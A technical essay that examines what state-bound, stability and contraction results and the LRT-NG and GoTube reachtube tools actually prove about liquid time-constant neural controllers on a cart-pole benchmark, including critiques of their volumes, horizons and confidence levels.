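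A wider range for f makes the computed bounds much looser. As f goes from 0.1 to 0.9, the neuron with τ = 10 and A = 1 settles between 0.5 and 0.9, but interval arithmetic gives a range from 0.1/1.0 = 0.1 to 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The state bound theorem guarantees that every state lies between 0 and 1, so a tool can clip its computed range to that interval without losing soundness.

Rewriting an expression can also tighten its bounds. The expression f/(1 + f) equals 1 − 1/(1 + f), and because f appears only once in the second form, interval arithmetic gives its exact range, 0.333 to 0.5. Rewriting also tightens the bounds on the rate of change. Let x lie between 0.3 and 0.5, with f between 0.5 and 1 and τ = A = 1 as before. The usual form of the equation gives a range for dx/dt of −0.5 to 0.55, while the form −x/τ + f·(A − x) gives the exact range, −0.25 to 0.4. The width of a reachtube can therefore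 depend on how the equation is written.

Rewriting does not solve the problem for the whole network, because a neuron's f depends on the states of other neurons, and each of those states usually appears in several neurons' equations. Storing a separate range for every neuron loses the information about which values occur together, as does a box around a controller's outputs. Much of the work in tools that enclose the whole closed loop goes into keeping that information.

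### Bounded neurons can still drop the pole

Hasani and colleagues write that the outputs of LTCs "never explode even if their inputs grow to infinity". This property is useful for a controller, but it falls far short of guaranteeing safety.

The cart-pole that Gruenbacher and colleagues analysed shows how far. The cart weighs 1 kg, the pole weighs 0.1 kg and is one metre long, and an LTC with eight neurons sets the force on the cart. The last step of the controller is

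F = 10·tanh(weighted sum of the neurons' states, plus a constant)

so the force is always between −10 and 10 newtons. (The tanh would enforce this even if the neurons' states did explode.)

Both theorems can hold while the controller fails to balance the pole. Suppose that all eight neurons stay at constant values within their limits and that the force is steady at almost 10 newtons. Under the published equations, a pole that starts upright and at rest passes 30 degrees after about a quarter of a second.

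Some states are also unrecoverable for any controller with this limit. A resting pole that leans at an angle θ starts to come back up only if F·cos θ/1.1 is larger than 9.81·sin θ. With a force of 10 newtons, the pole falls if θ is above about 43 degrees.

Knowing only that the controller's force stays between −10 and 10 newtons is enough to guarantee that the pole stays within 30 degrees for about a quarter of a second, since the worst case is a constant full push. A proof for any longer period must use the fact that the controller pushes in the right direction at the right time, which depends on its trained weights and on the plant. Similarly, an LTC that always commands a gentle left turn will steer the car off a straight road, even though its neurons are bounded.

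### Boundedness and stability

Hasani and colleagues call their state bound "state stability". Control engineers usually use "stability" for a stronger property, such as a system returning to rest after a disturbance or two runs under the same input converging. A bounded state does not guarantee either property in an LTC.

A single neuron that excites itself is enough to show this. Let τ = 1, A = 1 and f = 9/(1 + e^(−20·(x − 0.5))). The state bound keeps x between 0 and 1. If the neuron starts at 0.36, it falls to almost 0 and stays there. If it starts at 0.37, it climbs to 0.9 and stays there. Under the same input, a starting difference of 0.01 grows to about 0.9. This behavior is useful for memory but makes reachability analysis harder, since any enclosure that contains both starting values must grow to contain both outcomes.

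The group had already worked on stability for a simpler kind of network. In 2020, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, in *Gershgorin Loss Stabilizes the Recurrent Neural Network Compartment*, trained linear recurrent networks of the form

dx/dt = R·x + B·u

where u is the input and R and B are learned matrices. Without input, such a system dies away if every eigenvalue of R has a negative real part. (The eigenvalues are the growth rates of the system's natural modes.) Gershgorin's theorem, from 1931, gives a quick test. Take each row of R and add the sizes of its off-diagonal entries to its diagonal entry. If the total is negative in every row, all the eigenvalues have negative real parts. The team turned the test into a penalty for training:

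loss = sum over rows of max(0, diagonal entry + sizes of the other entries + ε)

with ε a small positive number. When the penalty is zero, the network is provably stable.

The test is stricter than necessary. The matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (0, −1) has both eigenvalues at −1, yet its first row sums to 2. Lechner and colleagues therefore compute the eigenvalues after each training step and apply the penalty only if one has a non-negative real part.

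In one task, a wheeled robot learned to avoid obstacles from laser scans, with all the networks trained on 3.2-second clips. On longer runs, the state of the unconstrained linear network exploded, and the robot passed none of the 17 obstacles. With the penalty it passed 15, as did an LSTM. A CT-RNN with its state clipped to a fixed range passed 16. In a second task, imitating a controller for a simulated running animal, the unconstrained network also had an eigenvalue with a positive real part but didn't explode. It scored 2,637, against 2,721 with the penalty, and this gap was smaller than the spread of the unconstrained network's scores.

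This result doesn't carry over to LTCs or CT-RNNs, because their equations are nonlinear. The proof also covers only the differential equation, not the program that approximates it. In the simulated task, the team ran the equation in explicit Euler steps of 0.166 time units. A mode with an eigenvalue of −20 shrinks quickly in the equation, but each step of that length would multiply it by −2.3, so its magnitude would grow.

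Lechner and colleagues say that their method does not prove the closed loop stable. They say such a proof would need detailed knowledge of the environment, a requirement they call "antagonistic to the idea of end-to-end learning".

### Contraction results for liquid networks

For nonlinear networks, the row test uses the matrix of slopes instead of one matrix R. The slopes record how fast each neuron's rate of change varies with each neuron's state. If every row passes by at least a fixed margin at every reachable state, the network is contracting, meaning that runs with the same input approach each other exponentially.

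For an LTC with sigmoid synapses, the state bound helps to turn this into a condition that anyone can check from the trained weights. A sigmoid with steepness γ has a slope of at most γ/4, so the network contracts if, for every neuron,

leak > sum over its recurrent synapses of (weight × γ × largest distance between the neuron's state and the synapse's level) / 4

The condition is hard to satisfy. The released software draws initial leaks and weights from 0.001 to 1 and steepness from 3 to 8. In the middle of those ranges, and with a distance of 1, a single recurrent synapse contributes 0.69, which already exceeds the leak of 0.5. A network that fails the condition may still be stable, because the condition ignores the extra damping that f provides. But unlike the state bound, contraction does not follow from the LTC equation alone.

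In *Liquid-Graph Time-Constant Network for Multi-Agent Systems Control*, Marino, Pacchierotti and Robuffo Giordano (2024) set out to prove incremental input-to-state stability for a relative of the LTC that controls a group of robots. Each robot runs a copy of the network and exchanges part of its state with its neighbours. The function f is a sum of ReLUs, so it is never negative, and the level A becomes a tanh of the inputs. Their theorem computes a rate c from the weights. If c is positive, the distance between two runs of the whole network that start in different states should shrink like e^(−c·t), up to an error proportional to the largest difference between their inputs.

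The proof by Marino and colleagues is flawed because their formula uses the largest leak where it should use the smallest. Each neuron has its own leak, and the smallest one limits how fast the whole network can forget its starting state. Their formula is right only when all the leaks are equal.

A small case shows that the error matters. Take one robot with two neurons whose leaks are 0.1 and 20. Let the first neuron excite itself with a weight of 4, let the tanh of the input be 0.9, and set all the other weights in f to zero. The formula gives c = 20 − 4 = 16, so a difference between two copies should vanish almost at once. But for positive x the first neuron follows

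dx/dt = 3.5·x − 4·x²

A copy that starts at 0 stays at 0, and a copy that starts at 0.01 climbs to 0.875. The theorem must use the smallest leak instead of the largest, and far fewer networks satisfy that version.

Even a correct version would describe only the network. In the cart-pole above, two runs that start slightly apart move further apart if no force acts, so they send the network increasingly different readings. In a contracting network, the effect of the starting state fades and the readings determine the response, whether or not that response keeps the pole upright. Contraction of the network would make runs of the whole system converge if the plant also damped differences, which an inverted pole does not, and if neither the network nor the plant amplified the other's changes enough to undo the damping.

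### What a closed-loop stability proof needs

The standard tool for the whole control loop is a Lyapunov function, which behaves like energy. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run. If it decreases everywhere on the boundary of the region where its value is below a chosen level, no run that starts in the region can leave. This guarantee holds for all time, whereas a reachtube covers only a finite horizon. If the region contains no state in which the pole has fallen, the pole never falls in any run that starts there.

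*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) applies this idea to a cart-pole, without a liquid network, and specifies everything that the LTC theorems leave out. It starts from the plant's equations, including the masses, the pole length and the friction between cart and ground. It limits the force to between −80 and 80 and restricts the state to a region where the cart is within 0.9 of the centre, the pole is within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of vertical, and both speeds are limited. It then computes regions that no run leaves.

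With an LTC controller of eight neurons, the Lyapunov function would have twelve arguments instead of four, because each neuron adds a variable. The state bound would help by giving the ranges of the eight neuron variables in advance, but finding the region for the cart and the pole would still be part of the proof.

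## Deterministic reachtubes for a liquid controller

Gruenbacher and colleagues computed a reachtube, which needs no Lyapunov function, for the cart-pole with an eight-neuron LTC controller. Their tool, LRT-NG (for "Lagrangian Reachtubes: The Next Generation"), enclosed every state that the closed-loop system could reach within 0.35 seconds from a ball of starting states with radius 0.0001. The method is sound, so the guarantee is not probabilistic. The ball is tiny and the time is short, largely because of how the tool builds its enclosures.

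### Following one run and bounding the others

The approach started with *Lagrangian Reachability* (Cyranka, Islam and colleagues, 2017). Like a Lagrangian description in mechanics, which follows pieces of material as they move, the method follows a single run from the centre of the starting ball and bounds how far every other run can drift from it. The reachable set at each time therefore lies inside a ball around that run.

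The drift depends on how sensitive the system is to its starting state. The cart-pole's pole, with no force acting, shows the idea with two variables. For small tilts, the constants that Gruenbacher and colleagues used give

dθ/dt = s and ds/dt = 15.8·θ

where θ is the tilt in radians and s is the rate of tilting. The sensitivity matrix F records how much each variable changes, at a later time, per unit change in each starting value. It starts as the identity matrix, because at time zero a change in a starting value is simply itself, and then follows its own differential equation:

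dF/dt = J·F

J is the matrix of slopes, as in the contraction test. For the free pole, its rows are (0, 1) and (15.8, 0). After 0.35 seconds, the rows of F are (2.13, 0.47) and (7.49, 2.13). A run that starts with 0.0001 radians more tilt therefore ends with 0.00021 radians more tilt and a tilt rate 0.00075 radians per second higher.

The stretching factor is the largest factor by which F lengthens any displacement. Here it is about 8.1, so every run that starts within 0.0001 of the centre is within about 0.00081 of the centre's trajectory after 0.35 seconds.

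In a nonlinear system the slopes depend on the state, so each run has its own F. LRT-NG has to bound all of them. It puts a box around the current enclosure, uses interval arithmetic to compute the range of every slope over that box, and integrates the equation for F with ranges in place of numbers. The result is a matrix of ranges that contains the F of every run from the starting ball. The mean value theorem then gives

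distance from the centre run ≤ Λ × starting radius

where Λ is an upper bound on the stretching factor over the whole matrix of ranges. Computing the exact maximum is difficult, so the tool runs several published bounding algorithms and keeps the tightest answer.

A larger enclosure needs a larger box, which gives wider ranges for the slopes, a wider matrix and a larger Λ, and so a larger enclosure at the next step. The growth from this feedback is barely noticeable at first, but then the tube blows up. LRT-NG uses Lohner's method, the rotating coordinates described earlier, to slow the growth of the matrix.

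### Choosing the shape of the enclosure

A round ball fits the free pole's reachable set poorly. After 0.35 seconds, the true set is an ellipse 8.1 times as long as the starting circle and 1/8.1 as wide, so its area is unchanged. The smallest round ball that contains it has 65 times that area.

LRT-NG therefore measures distance differently at each time step. If distance counts for less along one direction than another, a "ball" in the new measure is an ellipsoid in ordinary space. Such a measure is called a metric, and choosing it amounts to choosing the ellipsoid's shape. The 2017 version of the method searched for a good metric numerically, which was slow. The 2018 version used a formula that Gruenbacher and colleagues call "a correct result for the wrong optimization problem". It minimised the stretching factor, but an ellipsoid with a small stretching factor can still have a large volume.

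Their replacement minimises the volume. If A₀ is the matrix that defines distance at the start, the new one is

A = A₀ · F⁻¹

with F taken along the centre run. To measure a displacement, this first undoes the motion and then applies the original ruler. Every displacement has the length it had at the start, so the stretching factor is exactly 1. The proof that nothing beats this takes a few lines. The volume of any ellipsoid that the method can certify is proportional to Λⁿ divided by the determinant of A, where n is the number of variables. Whatever the choice of A, that quantity can't fall below det F / det A₀, and the formula reaches this floor. For the free pole it gives the true ellipse.

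The theorem applies to a single matrix F, from the centre run, but the tool has to cover a range of matrices. If the slope of 15.8 could be anything between 14 and 18, the entries of F would range over 1.99 to 2.32, 0.46 to 0.49, 6.4 to 8.9, and 1.99 to 2.32. Because interval arithmetic lets the four entries vary independently, the stretching factor in the "optimal" metric would rise from 1 to about 4.4, and the ellipse would grow to 19 times the starting area. It would then extend about 35 starting radii from its centre along its long axis.

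This uncertainty affects the ordinary round ball less in one respect, raising its stretching factor only from 8.1 to 9.5. The ball's area is 90 times the starting area, but it reaches no further than 9.5 starting radii. The ball and the ellipsoid both contain every reachable state, so their intersection does too, and its area is only about six times the starting area. LRT-NG computes both shapes at every step and uses the box around their intersection to compute the next range of slopes. Because that box feeds back into the matrix, trimming it early helps at every later step.

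### Errors in the centre run and in the solver

The centre run also needs care, because a computer can't follow it exactly. Earlier versions of the tool carried a small box containing the centre from one step to the next, and the box suffered from the wrapping effect. LRT-NG restarts each step from the box's midpoint and adds the discarded half-width to the radius of the enclosure:

new radius = Λ × starting radius + centre error

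Each step stretches the accumulated centre error in the same way as the ball, then adds the new half-width. Gruenbacher and colleagues prove that the resulting set still contains every reachable state.

To follow F, the tool takes simple steps of first, second or fourth order. Halving the step size roughly halves the total error at first order and divides it by about sixteen at fourth order. In *Under the Hood of a Stand-Alone Lagrangian Reachability Tool*, Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2019) explain that they prefer low orders because rigorous error bounds for high orders take a lot of computation when a system has many variables. Their prototype enclosed a system with twelve variables, but its enclosures blew up on several other systems, and they expected to have to raise the order. LRT-NG solved the problem mostly through the better metric and the intersection, and first order was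 enough for most of the benchmarks.

The correctness theorem for LRT-NG guarantees that the tube encloses the reachable states at each time stamp, while a safety proof also has to cover the times in between. The stamps for the LTC loop are a millionth of a second apart, so the missing margin is tiny, but a strict proof would have to add it.

### The cart-pole with an LTC controller

The loop has twelve state variables, four for the cart and pole and one for each of the eight neurons. Gruenbacher and colleagues trained the controller in a standard simulated environment and modeled the plant with differential equations that omit friction.

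The equation for each LTC neuron in their appendix sums over only the eight neurons, so no reading from the cart or the pole enters the network. The other neural controller in the same appendix, a CT-RNN of eight neurons, has an explicit term for those readings. As printed, the LTC would apply the same sequence of pushes whatever the pole did. This is probably an error in the write-up, but the appendix also omits the learned weights, so a reader can't rebuild the analysed loop from the paper alone.

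The starting ball is centred on a cart at rest in the middle of the track, with the pole tilted by 0.001 radians and all neurons at zero. Its radius is 0.0001, so the cart starts within a tenth of a millimetre of the middle and the pole's tilt starts between about 0.052 and 0.063 degrees, which excludes a perfectly upright pole. The ball also lets every neuron's state vary by up to 0.0001, which would be unnecessary for a real controller whose neurons are reset to zero.

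LRT-NG enclosed this loop for 0.35 seconds, in 350,000 steps, with an average volume of 4.49 × 10^-33. It continued to 0.57 seconds, with no volume reported for the longer run. Two established sound tools blew up earlier on the same problem. Flow\*, which represents sets as polynomials plus an error interval, did so before 0.29 seconds, and CAPD, which combines high-order steps with Lohner's method, before 0.33 seconds. The original LRT also failed to reach 0.35 seconds.

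The differences were larger with the CT-RNN controller. LRT-NG reached one second using steps ten times as long, while neither Flow\* nor CAPD got past 0.135 seconds.

*Robustness analysis of continuous-depth neural networks* (Neubauer, 2023), a dissertation by the tool's lead author under a later surname, calls LRT-NG the only symbolic tool able to handle such networks, compared with LRT, CAPD and Flow\*. For the LTC, that claim depends on the time horizon. Flow\* and CAPD both enclosed the LTC loop for part of the benchmark's 0.35 seconds, and CAPD had failed by a point just short of the end. The comparison also left out CORA, another established tool, which the 2020 paper leaves to future work.

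### What the volumes mean

A volume of 4.49 × 10^-33 is hard to picture, and its smallness is mostly an effect of having twelve dimensions. Gruenbacher and colleagues do not convert it, but the formula for the volume of a ball makes this easy. A ball of radius r in twelve dimensions has volume

π⁶/720 × r^12 ≈ 1.335 × r^12

so the reported average corresponds to a ball of radius 0.002. The same conversion works for the other benchmarks, with a different constant for each dimension. All the figures below are for first-order steps.

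| System | Variables | Starting radius | Time step | Horizon | Average volume | Radius of a ball with that volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, linear controller | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.001 s | 10 s | 8.4 × 10^-17 | 0.00006 |
| Cart-pole, CT-RNN | 12 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 s | 1 s | 3.9 × 10^-27 | 0.006 |
| Cart-pole, LTC | 12 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 s | 0.35 s | 4.49 × 10^-33 | 0.002 |
| Quadcopter | 17 | 0.005 | 0.0001 s | 2 s | 3.2 × 10^-54 | 0.0008 |

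The LTC loop began with a radius of 0.0001, so by this measure the tube was on average 20 times as wide as the starting ball. If the whole radius of 0.002 were pole tilt, it would be about 0.11 degrees. Flow\*'s reported average volume up to its failure is 0.23, which corresponds to a ball of radius 0.86, or 49 degrees of tilt. That is too large to support any safety argument about a pole. CAPD's average volume of 2.6 × 10^-18 corresponds to a radius of 0.033, or about 1.9 degrees.

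These radii are only a rough guide. An average over time hides the end of the run, where the sets are normally largest. A volume also does not limit any single variable. A twelve-dimensional ellipsoid that extends 0.001 in eleven directions and 3.4 in the twelfth has about the same volume as a ball of radius 0.002. If the twelfth direction were tilt, 3.4 radians would be more than half a turn. Gruenbacher and colleagues also plot the tube in the plane of cart position and tilt, which is more informative for safety, but the numbers they tabulate and compare between tools are volumes.

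Volume is better suited to measuring how much a tube overestimates the reachable set. As a set evolves under a differential equation, its volume grows or shrinks at a rate that depends only on how each variable affects its own rate of change. In the cart-pole with the linear controller, the only such effect near upright is the damping of the pole's tilt rate, at 1 per second. The true volume therefore decays like e^(−t), and its average over ten seconds is about 4.9 × 10^-17. LRT-NG comes close to this minimum on this benchmark, averaging 1.7 times the true volume with first-order steps and 1.5 times with higher orders. CAPD's average was more than 5,000 times the true volume, and Flow\*'s best was about 14,000 times.

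In the LTC loop, by contrast, the frictionless plant leaves volume unchanged near upright, and each neuron's leak reduces it. Only a neuron that strongly excites itself could increase it. The true set started with a volume of about 1.3 × 10^-48, and the tube's average volume was 3 × 10^15 times larger, which is a factor of 20 in each of twelve directions if spread evenly. Unless the trained network had a lot of self-excitation, the true set stayed at or below its starting volume, and nearly all of this difference was overestimation.

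### No unsafe set

Gruenbacher and colleagues write that LRT-NG is "able to verify" the LTC loop until 0.57 seconds, but what they computed is a tube. A safety property consists of a starting set, a time horizon and an unsafe set, and they specify no unsafe set for any benchmark. They give this as their reason for leaving out the tool C2E2, which builds its tubes with respect to a given set of unsafe states.

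The environment's termination rule is an obvious candidate for the third, the unsafe set. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the documentation for the standard version, CartPole-v1, an episode ends when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 from the centre. Otherwise it runs for 500 steps of 0.02 seconds each, or ten seconds. Adding this unsafe set would take very little computation. A short formula gives the half-width of an ellipsoid along any one variable from its metric, so a program could compare the tilt with 12 degrees at every time stamp.

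A successful check would still prove little, because a controller that applies no force would also pass. Without any force, a pole that starts in this ball is tilted by at most 0.14 degrees after 0.35 seconds and 0.32 degrees after 0.57 seconds.

A constant push of 10 newtons, by contrast, takes the pole past 12 degrees in about 0.17 seconds. The tube can rule out anything so drastic from this LTC in its first third of a second, for every starting state in the ball. One simulated run from the centre would make that very likely, because the other starting states are so close to it.

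Both the horizon and the starting set are small compared with the CartPole-v1 task. The enclosure covers 3.5 percent of a full episode, or 5.7 percent for the longer run. CartPole-v1 draws each of its four starting values at random between −0.05 and 0.05, and the ball covers about five trillionths of that range by volume. Covering the rest would take more than 200 billion balls of the same size, each with its own tube of 350,000 steps, and the proof would still stop at 0.35 seconds.

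The analysed loop also differs slightly from CartPole-v1, where the controller can only choose the direction of a fixed push at each step. The LTC in the equations instead varies its force continuously.

A finite tube can prove safety for all time if the set at some later time fits inside the starting set, because the tube then already covers everything that follows. This requires the starting set to surround a state to which the loop returns, and the enclosures to shrink. The LTC's tube met neither condition, because its starting ball sits to one side of the upright position and the tube was growing.

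### Dimension, stiffness and the size of the starting set

Gruenbacher and colleagues conclude that sound methods "still have a problem with high-dimensional stiff dynamics for long time horizons". A system is stiff if some of its variables change much faster than the behaviour of interest. In the cart-pole, a free pole takes about 0.17 seconds to double a small tilt, but the LTC benchmark used steps of a millionth of a second because some part of the network required a much finer resolution than the pole.

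The benchmarks partly separate the effects of dimension and stiffness. The two neural cart-poles have the same plant, number of variables, force limit and starting ball, but the CT-RNN loop reached one second, while the LTC loop reached 0.57 seconds with steps a tenth as long. Dimension can't explain that gap. The equations suggest two likely reasons. In the CT-RNN, every neuron leaks at the same fixed rate of 1 per second. In the LTC, a learned constant divides each neuron's whole equation, and active synapses add to the leak, so a trained neuron can be very fast. The error of a first-order step depends on the step length multiplied by the speed of the fastest variable, so a neuron ten times as fast needs steps a tenth as long for the same accuracy.

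The LTC also has a separate S-shaped curve for each of its 64 synapses, multiplied by the receiving neuron's state. Each curve appears in more than one entry of the slope matrix, and interval arithmetic loses precision by treating these appearances as unrelated. Without the trained weights, it is impossible to tell how much of the trouble came from this loss and how much from speed. With only one trained network of each kind, the gap could also be partly due to chance in training.

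The quadcopter result shows that LRT-NG can process 17 variables, but it is weak evidence about neural controllers of that size. Although LRT-NG enclosed the quadcopter for two seconds from a radius 50 times as large, the problem is much easier than the number of variables suggests. It has no neural controller. Its equations contain only products of variables, without S-shaped curves, and they include damping of the vehicle's rotation. Only nine of the 17 variables start with any uncertainty, which is probably why the converted radius in the table is smaller than the starting one.

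More variables increase the computation at each step, but not prohibitively. The sensitivity matrix has 16 entries for four variables, 144 for twelve and 289 for 17. Gruenbacher and colleagues ran everything on a laptop, and LRT-NG was somewhat faster than Flow\* and much slower than CAPD. With this method, the severe problem in high dimensions is covering the starting set. If each ball has to be small to keep the tube from blowing up, the number of balls needed to cover a useful region grows exponentially with the number of uncertain variables.

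How small the ball has to be depends on how nonlinear the system is. On a two-variable model of a heart cell, LRT-NG ended with a tighter tube than CAPD or Flow\* when the starting radius was 0.0001. When the radius was 0.001, LRT-NG's tube was the first to blow up, followed by CAPD's, while Flow\*'s stayed tight to the end. This is probably because a larger set bends more, and Flow\* stores curved sets while LRT-NG stores ellipsoids and boxes.

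For the LTC loop, the paper reports results only for a radius of 0.0001 and does not show how the horizon would change for a ball ten or a hundred times as large. The researchers propose stochastic methods to get past these limits. GoTube, which came out of that work, can start from larger balls because it gives up soundness.

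## Statistical reachtubes and what their confidence level covers

GoTube enclosed the cart-pole with the LTC controller for ten seconds, a full CartPole-v1 episode. LRT-NG's benchmark tube covered 0.35 seconds and its longest one 0.57 seconds. Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues presented the tool in the 2022 AAAI paper *GoTube*. Each GoTube enclosure comes with a confidence level, which was 95 percent for the ten-second result. This level covers less than a reader might assume, and with twelve variables the computed level can be far too high.

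### Searching for the worst run

Like LRT-NG, GoTube follows one run from the centre of the starting ball and bounds how far any other run can be from it. GoTube searches for the starting state whose run is farthest from the centre run at a given time, whereas LRT-NG computes one stretching factor for all runs. Each search uses runs that began at time zero, so overestimates do not build up from one time stamp to the next.

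The search can skip the inside of the starting ball. Under a differential equation with unique solutions, two runs never merge, and a small patch of states around an interior starting point spreads into a small patch around the state where that run ends. Some state in the second patch is farther from the centre run, so the interior point cannot be the worst one. The farthest run therefore always starts on the surface. (The argument needs the loop to follow a differential equation throughout.)

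The idea comes from Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR), which Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020) set out in *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*. SLR picks random points on the surface and, from each one not already covered, follows the gradient towards a nearby local maximum of the distance. Around each point it draws a cap, a patch of the surface from which all runs provably stay within a chosen limit. It stops when the caps are large enough to reach the desired confidence.

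The SLR paper contains only theory. When the team later implemented the method, it took too long even on the Dubins car, a simple model of a steered vehicle. They blamed the interval arithmetic that bounds the stretching factor, the computation needed for the gradient climbs, and the number of runs the method has to simulate. The interval arithmetic matters most in high dimensions. A cap's radius is inversely proportional to the bound, so a bound twice as large as necessary halves the radius of every cap. On the surface of a twelve-dimensional ball, this cuts a small cap's area by a factor of about 2,000.

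### How GoTube builds a ball

GoTube drops the gradient climbs and replaces the interval bound with an estimate. At each time stamp it works as follows:

1. It simulates the centre run and a batch of runs from random points on the surface.
2. It finds the largest distance, m, between any sampled run and the centre run. The ball's radius will be μ·m, where μ is a tightness factor slightly above 1. Most of the experiments used 1.1.
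3. For each sample it solves the sensitivity equation dF/dt = J·F along that sample's own run, which gives the sample's stretching factor λ.
4. It estimates Δλ, a limit on how fast λ changes from one starting point to another.
5. It gives each sample a cap whose radius r solves λ·r + Δλ·r² = μ·m − d, where d is the sample's own distance from the centre run.
6. It computes a confidence from the sizes of the caps. If this is below the target, it adds samples and repeats the calculation. Otherwise it outputs the ball and carries the samples forward to the next stamp.

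The left side of the equation in step 5 estimates how much farther out a run could end if it started a distance r from the sample. The right side is the distance from the sample's endpoint to the ball's edge, so samples that end closer to the centre run get larger caps.

The free pole from the previous section shows the difference. Its equation is linear, so every run has the same stretching factor, 8.1 after 0.35 seconds, and Δλ is zero. Suppose the runs start 0.0001 from the centre and the farthest sample ends 0.0008 from the centre run. With μ = 1.1, the ball's radius is 0.00088. A sample that ends 0.0003 from the centre run has a cap of radius (0.00088 − 0.0003)/8.1, or about 0.00007. The farthest sample's cap has a radius of only about 0.00001.

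In a nonlinear system, GoTube has to estimate Δλ, again by sampling. It draws a batch of random pairs of starting points, divides the difference between each pair's stretching factors by the distance between the points, and keeps the largest ratio. After repeating this for many batches, it fits an extreme value distribution, the standard model for maxima, to these maxima. After subtracting a margin for the limited number of batches, it finds a value that the largest ratio in a new batch should rarely exceed.

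### Ten seconds with the LTC controller

The team reused the LRT-NG benchmarks, with the same models and starting balls, and extended the time horizons. For the two neural cart-poles, at 95 percent confidence and μ = 1.1, they report these volumes:

| Controller | Horizon | LRT-NG: volume | GoTube: volume | GoTube: radius of a ball with that volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTC | 0.35 s | 4.5 × 10^-33 | 4.9 × 10^-37 | 0.0009 |
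| LTC | 10 s | blew up | 8.7 × 10^-21 | 0.021 |
| CT-RNN | 1 s | 3.9 × 10^-27 | 8.8 × 10^-34 | 0.0017 |
| CT-RNN | 10 s | blew up | 1.1 × 10^-19 | 0.026 |

Flow\*, CAPD and the original LRT failed at all four settings. On the short LTC run, GoTube's volume is about 9,000 times smaller than LRT-NG's, which corresponds to a radius about half as large in twelve dimensions.

GoTube's enclosures are balls, so their radius limits every variable at once, which an ellipsoid's volume does not. The volumes for the shorter runs are averages over the time stamps. If the ten-second figure is also an average and the tube has 500 stamps, no ball can have more than 500 times the average volume. Each ball's radius is then at most 0.035, which corresponds to a pole tilt within 2 degrees of the centre run's.

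With μ = 1.1, each ball's radius is only ten percent larger than the distance of an actual simulated run from the centre run. So at some point, a run that started 0.0001 from the centre was at least 0.019 away from the centre run, about 190 times as far. Nearly all of the tube's growth is real spreading of the loop's runs, whereas LRT-NG's tube was mostly overestimation.

This also makes it almost certain that the printed LTC equations leave out the readings from the cart and pole by mistake. Without feedback, small differences in tilt would double about every 0.17 seconds, and the runs would be radians apart within ten seconds, so the loop that GoTube enclosed must have had feedback.

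The LTC's starting ball still had a radius of only 0.0001. Gruenbacher and colleagues list the size of the initial ball among GoTube's advantages, but the evidence comes from a robot arm without a neural controller. With a starting radius of 0.05, GoTube's reachtube for the arm had an average volume of 4.1 × 10^-5 over 2.5 seconds, against 9.4 × 10^-3 for LRT-NG. At the original radius of 0.005, LRT-NG's reachtube was tighter for the first 3.5 seconds and GoTube's was slightly tighter after that.

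If the 190-fold growth held for larger starting sets, a radius of 0.05, the range of CartPole-v1's starting values, would grow to about 10. Linear scaling breaks down long before that, but a tube from such a set still may not be useful.

The paper gives neither the number of samples nor the runtime for the LTC tube. Every run in the main comparisons was limited to one hour on a workstation with one graphics processor. The Dubins car run used the full hour and 20,000 samples to build a 40-second tube at 99 percent confidence, while the other tools' tubes blew up at a horizon of around 20 seconds. Runtime is roughly proportional to the horizon, since each time stamp after the first takes about the same time to compute.

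The largest network in the GoTube paper was a CT-RNN with 16 neurons, trained to reproduce an oscillation, which GoTube enclosed over a two-second time horizon. The paper describes it as twice as complex as the models LRT-NG can handle, but this counts only neurons. There was no plant, so the full system had 16 variables, compared with 12 for the cart-pole. The published paper gives the tightest volume as 2.1 × 10^-3 in the text and 2.1 × 10^-38 in a figure caption, which correspond to radii of 0.74 and 0.005. The smaller volume is probably right, because it also appears in the earlier preprint. The runtime plot for this experiment, which varied μ, extends to about 75 minutes. The equivalent plot for a linear system stabilised by a CT-RNN extends to nearly seven hours.

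### One time stamp or the whole tube

GoTube checks its confidence separately at each time stamp, and its theorem applies to a single time stamp. A tube is correct only if every one of its balls is correct, which is a stronger condition.

A confidence level that holds for each reachable set does not necessarily hold for the whole reachtube. In the SLR paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues write of their guarantee that "This holds also for the whole Reachtube", since a reachtube is a series of reachable sets. The example command for the CT-RNN cart-pole in *GoTube*'s code repository uses stamps 0.02 seconds apart, or 500 in ten seconds, and SLR draws fresh samples for each stamp. If each of 500 balls independently had exactly a 95 percent chance of being correct, the probability that all were correct would be 0.95^500, or about 7 × 10^-12.

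GoTube keeps its samples from one stamp to the next, so errors at neighbouring stamps tend to occur together, and the true figure should be much better than that. But the theorem gives no figure for the whole tube. The standard remedy is a union bound, which bounds the chance of at least one error by the sum of the chances at each stamp. To keep the overall chance of error at or below 5 percent, each of the 500 stamps may have an error probability of only 0.0001.

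Covering the surface to this standard would be affordable, because the number of samples grows with the logarithm of the error probability. It would take about three times as many. The estimate of Δλ is the obstacle. The margin that GoTube subtracts is

√( ln(1/g) / (2n) )

where n is the number of batches of pairs and g is about half of the allowed error probability. The quantile that GoTube needs exists only if this margin is smaller than g. An error probability of 0.05 therefore requires at least 2,900 batches, while 0.0001 requires about 2 billion.

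### The worst point gets the smallest caps

There is a more serious problem with the confidence at a single stamp. GoTube computes the chance that the caps cover the worst starting point with a formula that Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2021) derive in the appendix to the preprint of *GoTube*:

1 − (1 − a₁)·(1 − a₂)· … ·(1 − a_N)

where a₁ to a_N are the shares of the surface that the N caps occupy. This is the chance that caps of these sizes, dropped at random, would cover a point that has nothing to do with their sizes. But the worst point does have something to do with them. Samples close to it end up far from the centre run, so they get the smallest caps, while the large caps belong to samples elsewhere on the surface. Multiplying the shares as if size and position were independent overstates the chance of covering the worst point.

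For example, in a linear system with twelve variables that stretches one direction far more than all the others, a cap can cover the worst point only if the ball is large enough. With μ = 1.1, this means that some sample must reach at least 91 percent of the true maximum distance. About one random starting point in 60,000 does so. GoTube would need about 180,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of finding one. According to the formula, about 1,100 are enough, but the real chance of finding one with 1,100 samples is about 2 percent.

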